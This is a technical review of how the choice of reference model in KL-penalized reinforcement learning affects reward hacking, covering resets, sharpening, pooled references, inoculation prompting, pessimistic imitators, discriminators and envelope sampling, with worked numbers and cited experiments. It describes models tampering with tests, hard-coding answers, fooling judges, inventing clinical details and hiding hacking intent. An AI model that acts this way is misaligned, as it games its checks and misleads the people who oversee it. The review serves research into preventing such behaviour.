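In two of those runs, the judge had accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time before training. Once most responses were "{", the average acceptance rate approached that of "{", so "{" had little advantage left. "Thought process:" was still more likely than average to earn a reward, and it took over. This can happen only if the policy still produces the second exploit. In the fourth run, the second exploit had disappeared from the responses, and the first remained the most common.

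## Which existing model should serve as the reference?

A developer who can sample one model for exploits can also sample several and choose the best as the reference. Few developers do this. The SFT model usually serves as both the starting policy and the reference, according to *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

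But the starting policy determines what the first samples contain, while the reference determines how heavily each response is penalized. Of the two, only the reference affects the ideal optimum, so a developer could start from the SFT model and penalize distance from some other model.

### The pretrained model and the supervised model

A pretrained model hasn't been trained on a reward or on SFT examples, so it can't have learned exploits from either. It may still have picked up ideas for cheating from its pretraining text. It may also have picked up sycophancy, as the models that Yang and colleagues tested had. A pretrained reference mainly protects the knowledge and variety that later training can narrow. *Direct Advantage Regression* lists preserving earlier knowledge as one purpose of the penalty.

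The drawback of using the pretrained model as the reference is that the penalty also applies to everything SFT taught. Suppose that answering like an assistant adds 0.01 nats per token relative to the pretrained model. An answer of 1,000 tokens then adds 10 nats, more than the 6.9 nats for always using an exploit that the reference produces once in a thousand attempts. If the developer lowers β until the penalty no longer prevents useful answers, it will no longer prevent the exploit either.

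An SFT reference avoids this problem. It preserves instruction-following and the expected format, and in RLHF the reward model was trained on its responses. But an SFT model can learn any exploit that appears in its training examples, as the models in *Countdown-Code* did.

When the SFT reference is a distilled model, it may also have lost useful behavior, and a developer who only read its outputs would miss the loss. Cha and Cho built an artificial distribution with eight clusters, a model that covered six of them, and a distilled version that covered four. Samples from the two models were equally plausible under the true distribution, with an average log-density of −2.27 for both. But coverage, measured as the average log-density that each model gave to samples from the true distribution, fell from −2.01 to −2.96 after distillation.

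Cha and Cho found the same problem in small language models from the SmolLM2 family, which earned substantially less reward when distillation came before preference training than when it came after. Distillation might remove a rare exploit in the same way, though Cha and Cho did not test this. It would probably keep a common exploit.

### A checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning

Using a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning as the reference protects skills the model learned from rewards, whereas an SFT reference would pull the model away from them. But the checkpoint also carries any exploits the earlier reward reinforced, and it can preserve them after the developers fix the verifier.

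On the hard coding task, no honest attempt passes, and earlier training has raised tampering to 96% of attempts. The developers now correct the verifier so that tampering earns 0. Every response then earns the same reward, so the optimal policy is the reference itself. The model therefore keeps tampering on 96% of attempts at any β if the reference is the checkpoint from that earlier training, but tampering falls back to one attempt in a thousand if the reference is the original SFT model.

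*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) has the most relevant experiment, though it compares starting policies rather than reference policies. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect new preferences, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The researchers started each round from the SFT model, the last round's policy, or an interpolation between policies. Restarting from the SFT model and pooling all the preference data consistently led to less over-optimization, and no other method achieved a better trade-off between KL divergence and true reward.

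Policies that continued from the previous round first had to recover from its over-optimization, and they also lost variety. Their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Interpolation did better with a larger reward model, so the SFT model may not always be the best model to restart from.

### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers replace the reference partway through a run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did so when scores on a programming benchmark fell sharply, or when progress stalled and the KL divergence suddenly rose. It reset the optimizer's internal state at the same time, which restored stability and allowed further improvement. But a sudden rise in KL divergence can also mean that the policy has found an exploit, and making the current policy the reference resets the divergence to zero.

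The exponential tilt shows what resets do in the ideal case. Each round applies the same tilt to the result of the round before, so after k rounds

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

This is also the optimum of a single round at β/k. Resetting the reference therefore weakens the penalty relative to the original model, even though β never changes. The table shows the hard coding task at β = 0.5, starting from a reference that tampers once in a thousand attempts. KL divergences are in nats.

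| Round | Tampering at the optimum | KL from the round's reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.16 | 6.4 |

Tampering reaches 96%, the same as in one round at β = 0.1, but the divergence the developer sees in each round never exceeds half a nat. A developer who resets the reference should therefore also keep measuring the distance from the original model.

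If exploits and honest successes earn the same reward, resetting the reference doesn't change the ideal exploit share on each prompt. But if real training has raised that share, a penalty toward the original reference pulls it back down. After a reset, the penalty pulls the share only toward the level it had reached when the reference was reset.

A continuously updated reference can cause the same trouble. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with a reference that was a moving average of its own recent versions. In one task, the reward measured whether the requested text was legible. When the reference followed the policy quickly, training sped up, but divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The generator ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds.

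To limit this drift, Zhu and colleagues added a second penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the pretrained model. Strengthening this penalty typically made the images look better but slowed training. They used the pretrained model with guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely, because they expected the weaker unguided version to pull the generator toward poor images. A fixed reference therefore has to produce good outputs as well as be free of the exploit.

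### Why resets did better than the formula predicts

Resets are more useful in practice than the formula suggests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested them on summaries of Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the true objective. It labeled the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model and evaluated the finished policies.

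One run reset the reference every 200 steps at β = 0.3, and another kept the original reference at β = 0.06. The researchers expected the two runs to match by step 1,200. The proxy rewards were similar by then, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Model | SFT | Fixed reference | With resets |
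|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the path training takes. They argue that errors in a reward model often form sharp peaks, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score. In their runs, the gradient grew at the start of each round and shrank after the reward leveled off. As the gradient shrank, the policy settled in a flatter region, where small parameter changes hardly affected the reward. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's own responses, so the next round began in a region where its scores were more reliable.

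The measurements fit this account, and longer rounds generally gave better results. The proof is less directly relevant because it assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The benefit disappeared in a second set of experiments on general instructions. The win rates with resets were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference.

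The paper also warns that a flat region can be wrong. In test tampering, for example, the script returns 1 no matter how the model deletes the failing check, so small changes to the exploit don't lower its reward. Nothing in the explanation suggests that resets would steer a policy away from such an exploit, and the formula shows how they would make it part of the reference.

### Training without a reference

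Training without a reference avoids having to score every sampled response with a second model. It also lets the policy learn behavior that a reference would almost never produce. But the policy can still use exploits it had at the start of training, and the objective has no term to preserve useful behavior that the reward doesn't measure.

Results on grade-school mathematics show how much this depends on the verifier. The same researchers trained each of two Qwen 2.5 models twice, once with a rule that checked the answer and once with a small language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer but could still be fooled. The figures are accuracy on test problems.

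| Verifier | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty slowed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty. In one example, the smaller model exploited the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. An ordinary model presumably rarely writes such text, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect an exploit that was already likely under the reference.

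A penalty also doesn't guarantee honest behavior. In follow-up runs in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) again found that models trained with a penalty learned to hack and that their stated reasoning became less faithful.

### Does a more conservative checkpoint hack less?

One could also choose a reference model whose earlier training kept it close to known behavior. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can backfire. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B by direct preference optimization, with β set to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. The version with the highest β was the most conservative, because its training held it most tightly to the initial model.

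Each version then trained online on mathematics problems, learning from scores on its own new responses. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the true objective was exact-answer accuracy. The penalty in each run measured distance from that run's starting checkpoint, so the three runs had three different references.

Sahoo and colleagues divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They measured hacking damage by adding up this gap over time whenever it was positive. The damage was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

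The proposed mechanism is that conservative training narrows the range of responses, the reward models disagree more about responses in that range, and online training then exploits the disagreement. Disagreement among the three reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

Other measurements fit the mechanism poorly. The three checkpoints' outputs were almost equally varied, with entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, entropy rises with β, which is the opposite of what the mechanism requires. The most conservative version's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, where the scores should be more reliable.

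The damage figures are also fragile. The gap was negative for most of the training, and in the least conservative run it reached about −3 million. A value that large suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero, so the division may have distorted the results. The strength of the online penalty also depended on β, so we can't attribute the differences to the checkpoints alone. Finally, the ordering is based on three runs without error bars, and three unrelated results would come out in increasing order one time in six.

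Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of β and one model family. They also don't report how often each checkpoint exploited the reward models before online training began. Their results are a reason to test a conservative checkpoint before trusting it, but weak evidence that conservatism causes hacking.

### An older reference or a newer one

No published experiment seems to have varied only the reference's exploit rate. *Countdown-Code* varied the number of cheats in the SFT data, and Lyu and colleagues varied the dose of planted exploits, but both changed the starting policy. A direct test would start every run from the same policy, with the same reward and β, but penalize distance from a different reference in each. It would then compare the exploit share on each prompt across runs.

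Without such a test, the developer faces a trade-off. An older reference has had less time to learn exploits from rewards. But it has also had less of the training that taught the model to solve tasks honestly, so a strong penalty may undo some of that training.

The reference with the lower exploit rate isn't always the safer one. Suppose an older model tampers with the tests in 0.1% of attempts and repairs the program in 1%, while a newer one tampers in 1% and repairs the program in 30%. Repairing and tampering both earn a reward of 1, and failing earns 0.

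| | Older reference | Newer reference |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering before training | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tampering at the optimum, β = 1 | 0.27% | 1.8% |
| Tampering at the optimum, β = 0.1 | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Honest repair at the optimum, β = 1 | 2.7% | 53% |
| Honest repair at the optimum, β = 0.1 | 91% | 97% |

The older reference leads to less tampering when β is above about 0.26, and the newer one does below that. Under a strong penalty, the policy's exploit rate stays near the reference's. Under a weak penalty, nearly every attempt passes, so the amount of tampering depends on the share of the reference's passing attempts that are exploits, which is 9.1% for the older model and 3.2% for the newer one. A developer comparing candidates by sampling therefore needs to count honest successes as well as exploits, using the prompts and β planned for training.

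## Can a more trustworthy reference be built?

If every available model has the exploit, the developer can try to build a better reference. The methods differ mainly in how much someone must know about the exploit. Some require judging whether each training example uses it, while others need only a source of behavior in which it is rare.

### Cleaning the examples

The most direct method is to remove exploits from the SFT examples. The check must be independent of the training reward, because keeping every example that passed the tests also keeps the hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, checking each expression against the original problem and discarding every cheat before SFT kept cheating near zero during later reinforcement learning. This filtering also preserved honest work better than any other method the researchers tried.

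The check had to run only once, on a fixed set of 15,599 examples. Checking every response during reinforcement learning would have been far more work. Five passes through 4,000 problems, with, say, eight responses to each problem on each pass, would produce 160,000 responses. If a person needed five minutes for each check, the examples would take about 1,300 hours and the responses about 13,000.

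A check that misses some hacks can add little to the penalty for hacking. Suppose it catches nine in ten, so that the share of hacks in the examples falls from 1.2% to 0.12%. If the model imitates these examples closely, a policy that always hacks is then ln 10, or 2.3 nats, further from the reference. At β = 0.01, that lowers its reward by only another 0.02. Partial cleaning is more useful for lowering exposure, because the exploit is initially rewarded a tenth as often. In a short training run, that may be enough to keep the policy from learning it.

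Where no exact check exists, a detector can be used instead. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes GRIFT, which identifies hacked responses from the gradients they produce. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics and coding problems with loopholes and stopped after 10 or 20 steps, before hacking became dominant. They used GRIFT to filter out hacked responses and fine-tuned the model on the rest, which reduced hacking and improved true performance. Stopping early matters because the filter has few non-hacked responses to keep once nearly every response is a hack.

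Even a perfect check of outcomes can miss responses that teach a model to hack. In *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the researchers discarded every response that hacked and trained only on those with honest outcomes, yet the model became more inclined to hack. The written reasoning in the retained responses discussed hacking more than usual. A developer cleaning examples for a reasoning model therefore needs to check the reasoning as well as the final code.

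### Asking for the exploit during training

The model in that experiment paid extra attention to hacking because it wrote the responses under one prompt and then trained on them under another. A similar mismatch can also reduce hacking. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) left the hacked examples in the data and changed the prompts to ask for the hack. For example, they added an instruction that the code should work only on the provided test case and fail on all other inputs. They removed the instruction after training.

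The hope is that the model learns to hack only when asked. This may work because a model that already follows an instruction to hack has little left to learn from the hacked answer, so training changes its ordinary behavior less.

Wichers and colleagues first tried this on a pretrained Qwen 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using coding examples that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model gave more correct solutions than the original model, presumably because it had learned the format and syntax from the hacks. All four prompts worked better than training normally and then, at test time, adding an instruction to write a general solution. Unrelated instructions during training, such as a request to avoid a certain programming language, worked much worse.

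The developer doesn't have to identify which examples contain the exploit, but does have to describe the exploit accurately. In another test, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, and the researchers didn't want the model to rely on this pattern. A prompt that asked for higher ratings for reviews mentioning ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. Vaguer prompts did less well, and prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse.

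Small differences in wording also matter. In a test of sycophancy on arithmetic problems, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user did not reduce agreement with wrong answers, though they did reduce praise.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing among prompts by measuring how strongly each one elicits the exploit from the model before training. In four of the five cases they examined, this measure correlated with how well the prompt worked (coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90). The measure failed for the pretrained Qwen model, which did not hack under any of the prompts.

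They studied only supervised training, so their results don't show what happens when an inoculated model becomes the reference for reinforcement learning. This gap matters because Hu and colleagues found that SFT could hide a tendency that later reinforcement learning brought out.

*Countdown-Code* provides a comparison with other methods of stopping cheating, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model in the study. The prompting and penalty methods kept the contaminated SFT model and changed only the reinforcement learning. All the methods brought cheating below 20% but had very different effects on honest work.

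| Method | What the developer needs | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper | A description of the exploit | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to tamper | A description of the exploit | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompt | A description of the exploit | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for tampering | A detector running throughout training | Recovered and kept improving |
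| Removing hacks before SFT | An exact check, run once | About 78% |

Inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction, but cleaning the examples also did so and harmed honest work less. The comparison covers one model and one kind of exploit, so the ranking may not hold for others.

Inoculation also leaves the behavior in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work found that this instruction reduced the broader misbehavior that such training can cause, but the paper reports that the misbehavior returned under various other system prompts, including a harmless one. A developer who audits an inoculated reference should therefore sample it with the exact prompts planned for reinforcement learning. A prompt that stresses passing the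 tests might be close enough to the inoculation prompt to bring the hacks back.

Jose and Stastny tried other ways of changing the context. Their inoculation prompts for reinforcement learning describe known hacks with worked examples, and one version adds that hacking is helpful because it exposes weak environments. They also fine-tuned the model on documents with a similar message, but found that this did not protect it from the wider misalignment that can follow from learning to hack.

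*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labeling training examples by how they are evaluated, so that the model might generalize from weak to stronger evaluation. The method keeps a connection between the flawed feedback and the desired behavior that inoculation tries to break. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

### Sharpening the reference

A developer who can't describe the exploit might still know that it is rare. Raising the reference's probabilities to a power α above 1 and normalizing them would then make the exploit rarer. This raises the odds between any two responses to the same power, so at α = 2, odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 10,000.

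Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, show how this fits into the penalized objective. With β as the penalty coefficient, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

This is the ordinary exponential tilt of a sharpened reference. Keeping the original reference and adding β(α − 1) · log π₀(y) to the reward gives the same result. The added term favors responses that are more probable under the original reference.

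Suppose the only two responses are an honest attempt that fails and an exploit that earns a reward of 1, and the reference policy favors the honest attempt 100 to 1. Without sharpening, the exploit reaches half the probability when β falls to 0.22. With α = 2, it reaches half when β falls to 0.11. Sharpening also changes the odds between exploits and honest successes that earn the same reward, which the ordinary tilt cannot do. At α = 2, odds of 1 exploit to 10 honest successes become 1 to 100.

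But if the exploit is the more common response, sharpening makes it even more common. At α = 2, odds of 3 to 2 in its favor become 9 to 4. On the hard coding task, the reference is a thousand times as likely to tamper as to repair the program. If tampering and repairing were each a single response, the same sharpening would make tampering a million times as likely as repairing.

Sharpening can also favor a short, stereotyped exploit that is rare in the reference, because the power applies to individual responses and honest work usually takes many forms. Suppose 99% of the reference's responses are honest and spread evenly over 10,000 different programs, while the remaining 1% are one identical edit that deletes the test. Each honest program then has a probability of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the edit's. Squaring the probabilities gives the honest programs a combined weight of 0.000098 and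 the edit a weight of 0.0001. After normalization, the exploit has risen from 1% to slightly over half.

Wang and colleagues tested their method without training a policy. In one experiment, a vision-language model answered multiple-choice science questions while a simulated reward favored a wrong answer at a chosen rate. They used 200 questions with known answers to set α and the weight on the reward, then tested on 4,041 others. When the reward was reliable, the method mostly followed it. As the reward got worse, the method limited the damage, with accuracy falling toward that of the reference alone.

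Sharpening the reference without using the reward improved accuracy only slightly. Ordinary sampling from the LLaVA-1.5 model was correct 63.4% of the time, and always choosing its most probable answer, which is the limit of sharpening as α grows, was correct 66.1% of the time. Sharpening could not correct the other 34% of questions because the model's most probable answer to them was wrong.

### Combining several references

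Another option is to combine models with different faults. Wang and colleagues raise each model's probabilities to a separate power and multiply the results, a method called a logarithmic opinion pool. Suppose one reference tampers in 10% of attempts and another in 0.001%. If both powers are ½ and there are only two possible responses, the pool tampers in about 0.1% of attempts. Choosing one of the two models at random for each attempt would give about 5%.

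The benefit of pooling depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In a simple calculation by the same researchers, each model has a score for how much it favors the correct answer over the wrong one, and this score varies randomly from question to question. If the average score equals its standard deviation, one model is right 84% of the time. Pooling four models would raise accuracy to 98% if their errors were independent, but only to 90% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise accuracy above 92%. References distilled from the same stronger model may well share its hacks, in which case pooling them would not help much.

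They also pooled four small language models on grade-school mathematics, again using 200 questions to set the weights. One model generated up to 200 answers to each question, and the weighted pool selected among them. The table shows average accuracy on the remaining 1,119 questions.

| Model generating the answers | Sampling alone | Pool's top choice | Best-of-N baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 43.7% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
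| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, received the largest weight in all four cases, and the pool added little when that model generated the answers. Much of the gain may therefore come from a strong model judging a weaker one's answers. None of these tests included a reference with a known exploit, so they support using pooling to improve accuracy but don't show that it removes exploits.

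### An imitator that asks for help

In the tampering example, the pool's rate was between those of its two members. A more cautious rule would assign each action the lowest probability that any credible model gives it. Cohen and colleagues propose such a reference, adapted from earlier work by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. Unlike the ordinary Bayesian imitator, it avoids leaving some probability on simple actions that the trusted people would never take.

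The pessimistic imitator considers many hypotheses about how the trusted people behave and updates their weights as it sees more data. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction θ of the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

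Suppose it has kept two hypotheses about a team of engineers:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Report failure | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Edit the tests | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 35% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the hypotheses equal weight would edit the tests 17.5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never edits them, because one credible hypothesis gives that action zero probability.

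The guarantee has two steps. Let μ be the hypothesis that correctly describes the trusted people and w(μ) its initial weight. If θ is less than δ · w(μ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator always keeps μ. As long as it does, the imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the people themselves would. Dividing a policy's probabilities by smaller numbers gives larger ratios, so

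KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

Any policy within a given number of nats of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the trusted people. If those people never edit the tests, a policy that sometimes edits them is infinitely far from the imitator. Nobody has to list the exploit or even know it exists. But the guarantee covers only what the trusted people never do. If the imitator learned from o4-mini's examples in *Countdown-Code*, it could give cheating as much probability as o4-mini did.

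The drawback is that this takes human attention. In the original work, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubed probability of asking for help, summed over all steps, is finite. Requests must therefore become rare, but possibly quite slowly. For example, a probability of t^(−0.4) at step t satisfies the condition. At that rate, the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps and would still be asking on 0.4% of steps by then.

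A smaller θ is safer, but it also makes the imitator ask for help more often. If the shortest description of the trusted people takes 1,000 bits, their initial weight might be about 2^(−1000), and θ has to be even smaller. The imitator then keeps a huge number of hypotheses, and each additional one can only lower the probability of acting. In the extreme case, every action has a probability of zero and the imitator can only ask for help.

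Nobody has tested the method on a large language model because nobody knows how to compute it at that scale. An obvious approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where catastrophic outcomes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Models that share pretraining data might all have learned the same exploit, and the lowest probability they assign to it would then still be high. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying this close to human behavior could limit what a very capable system achieves.

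### A reward learned from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also shape the reward directly. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's own responses. The policy's reward is the verifier's score multiplied by the discriminator's estimate that the response is a demonstration. A response that fails the tests gets no reward, and one that passes gets more if it resembles the demonstrations. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so an exploit becomes easier to detect as the policy uses it more.

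They tested this on a version of *Countdown-Code* with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, and 10% of them were hacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same SFT model led to hacking rates above 96%, whether β was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and accuracy on the true task rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on the true reward. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to near zero.

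Damani and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, and hacked answers share many tokens with the SFT model's usual output. But the penalties on individual tokens add up to the divergence of the whole response, and the coefficients were so small that they would barely penalize even a policy that always hacked. The experiment shows only that the discriminator did better than a very weak KL penalty.

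The method also worked when a tenth of the demonstrations were hacks, which is more surprising. An ideal discriminator estimates the chance that a response is a demonstration as ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is the frequency of that kind of response among the demonstrations and π is its frequency among the policy's passing responses. If there are only two kinds of response, the rewards are as follows.

| Hacks among the policy's passing responses | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest solution |
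|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The two rewards are equal when hacks make up 10% of the policy's passing responses, the same share as in the demonstrations. Below that, hacks earn more than honest solutions. In theory, the method should therefore prevent hacking from taking over but not reduce it below the level in the demonstrations. At the accuracy the researchers reached, a 10% share would mean a hacking rate of about 6% or 7% of all responses. The observed rate was 1%, and the theory doesn't explain why it was lower. The researchers caution that the method will not always prevent reward hacking.

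When the researchers added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a hack still earned the verifier's full point after the discriminator had identified it, and performance on this task was much worse. The method also depends on which features the discriminator can see. In a story-writing task, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, which made training unstable. One that read short descriptions of plot, style and tone gave more useful feedback.

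### Choosing which responses to check

Expert labels can correct a reward only where someone collects them. If an exploit occurs in one of every thousand responses from the reference, a sample of eight has less than a 1% chance of including it. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which keeps the reference but chooses other responses for labeling. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the reference against the corrected judge.

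The method starts from the policy that would result from training against the uncorrected judge. That policy produces the judge's favorite mistakes far more often than the reference does. But the corrected judge may favor still other responses, so the method also asks how common each response could become if the judge's score for it were wrong. Let p be the response's probability under the judge-trained policy and σ the largest error considered plausible for it. A tilt can then raise its probability to at most

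p / (p + (1 − p) · exp(−σ/β))

The method samples each response in proportion to this number. With β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a response with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.88, less than twice its probability, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.069, nearly seven times its probability. Rare responses therefore become more likely relative to common ones.

Envelope sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In a model with K different bad responses that together make up a fraction ε of the reference's output, finding nearly all of them takes on the order of K log K labels with envelope sampling, and 1/ε times as many with samples from the reference. No other way of choosing responses can do it with substantially fewer than K log K labels.

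The trivia experiment fits this prediction. Training against the uncorrected judge, which rewarded agreement with the user's wrong answer, would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the reference's own answers would still leave the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and didn't reveal the judge's flaw. Using 256 labels from envelope sampling instead, about half of them on wrong answers, would reduce the error rate to 2.1%.

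That calculation corrected the judge only on the exact answers that had been labeled. A second experiment tested whether a few labels could correct it more generally. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge favored notes that included vital signs, even when the model had invented them. The researchers labeled eight notes, used another language model to rewrite the judge's instructions based on the labels, and then trained Qwen3-4B.

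| | Before training | Labels on the reference's notes | Labels from envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Overall quality (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The labels and quality scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians, so the experiment shows agreement with a stronger model, not clinical safety. The theory assumes that the judge is close to the true objective, which the researchers admit usually can't be verified. The advantage also shrinks when the reference often produces the exploit. If it does so once in twenty responses, 256 ordinary samples would include about 13 examples.

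### Why not correct the reward instead?

Envelope sampling corrects the reward and leaves the reference unchanged, which raises an objection to the other methods. Someone has to recognize an exploit to remove it from the reference, and anyone who can recognize it could make the verifier reject it instead, so the reference would no longer need cleaning.

This is largely right when the check is reliable and takes little enough time and compute to run on every response. In *Countdown-Code*, every cheat requires an edit to a protected part of a file, so a simple comparison of the files before and after would catch it. Subtracting up to 0.75 from the reward for a detected cheat allowed honest performance to keep improving. The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed HumanEval's visible tests and from 14% to 3% on a set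 of LeetCode problems.

Even after the reward is corrected, a penalty for diverging from a flawed reference policy can preserve the exploit. A developer who has an easy check for the exploit should therefore correct the reward and clean the reference, since running the check on the SFT examples takes little extra work.

The objection fails when the check takes too much work to run throughout training. An expert might have time to inspect a fixed set of examples, or eight clinical notes, but not hundreds of thousands of new responses. It also fails when the developer understands the exploit only in general terms. A developer who knows that some examples contain hard-coded answers, but can't identify them, can write an inoculation prompt but not a verifier.

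Using a check as a reward can also make it less reliable. *Countdown-Code* cites work by Bowen Baker and co-authors in which a model under stronger optimization pressure moved from obvious hacks to ones that concealed its intent. Filtering a fixed set of examples can still miss hacks, but it puts no pressure on the model that wrote the examples to hide its hacks.

The objection does not apply to the pessimistic imitator and the discriminator, because neither requires anyone to recognize the exploit. But both need demonstrations that are mostly honest. Developers may be able to find these for programming. Finding them is harder for sycophancy, because pretrained models already show it and people often reward it. If most demonstrations flatter the user, the discriminator will reward flattery and the pessimistic imitator will allow it. Someone then has to judge which answers are right, and can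 put that judgment directly into the reward, as the penalty on agreement does.
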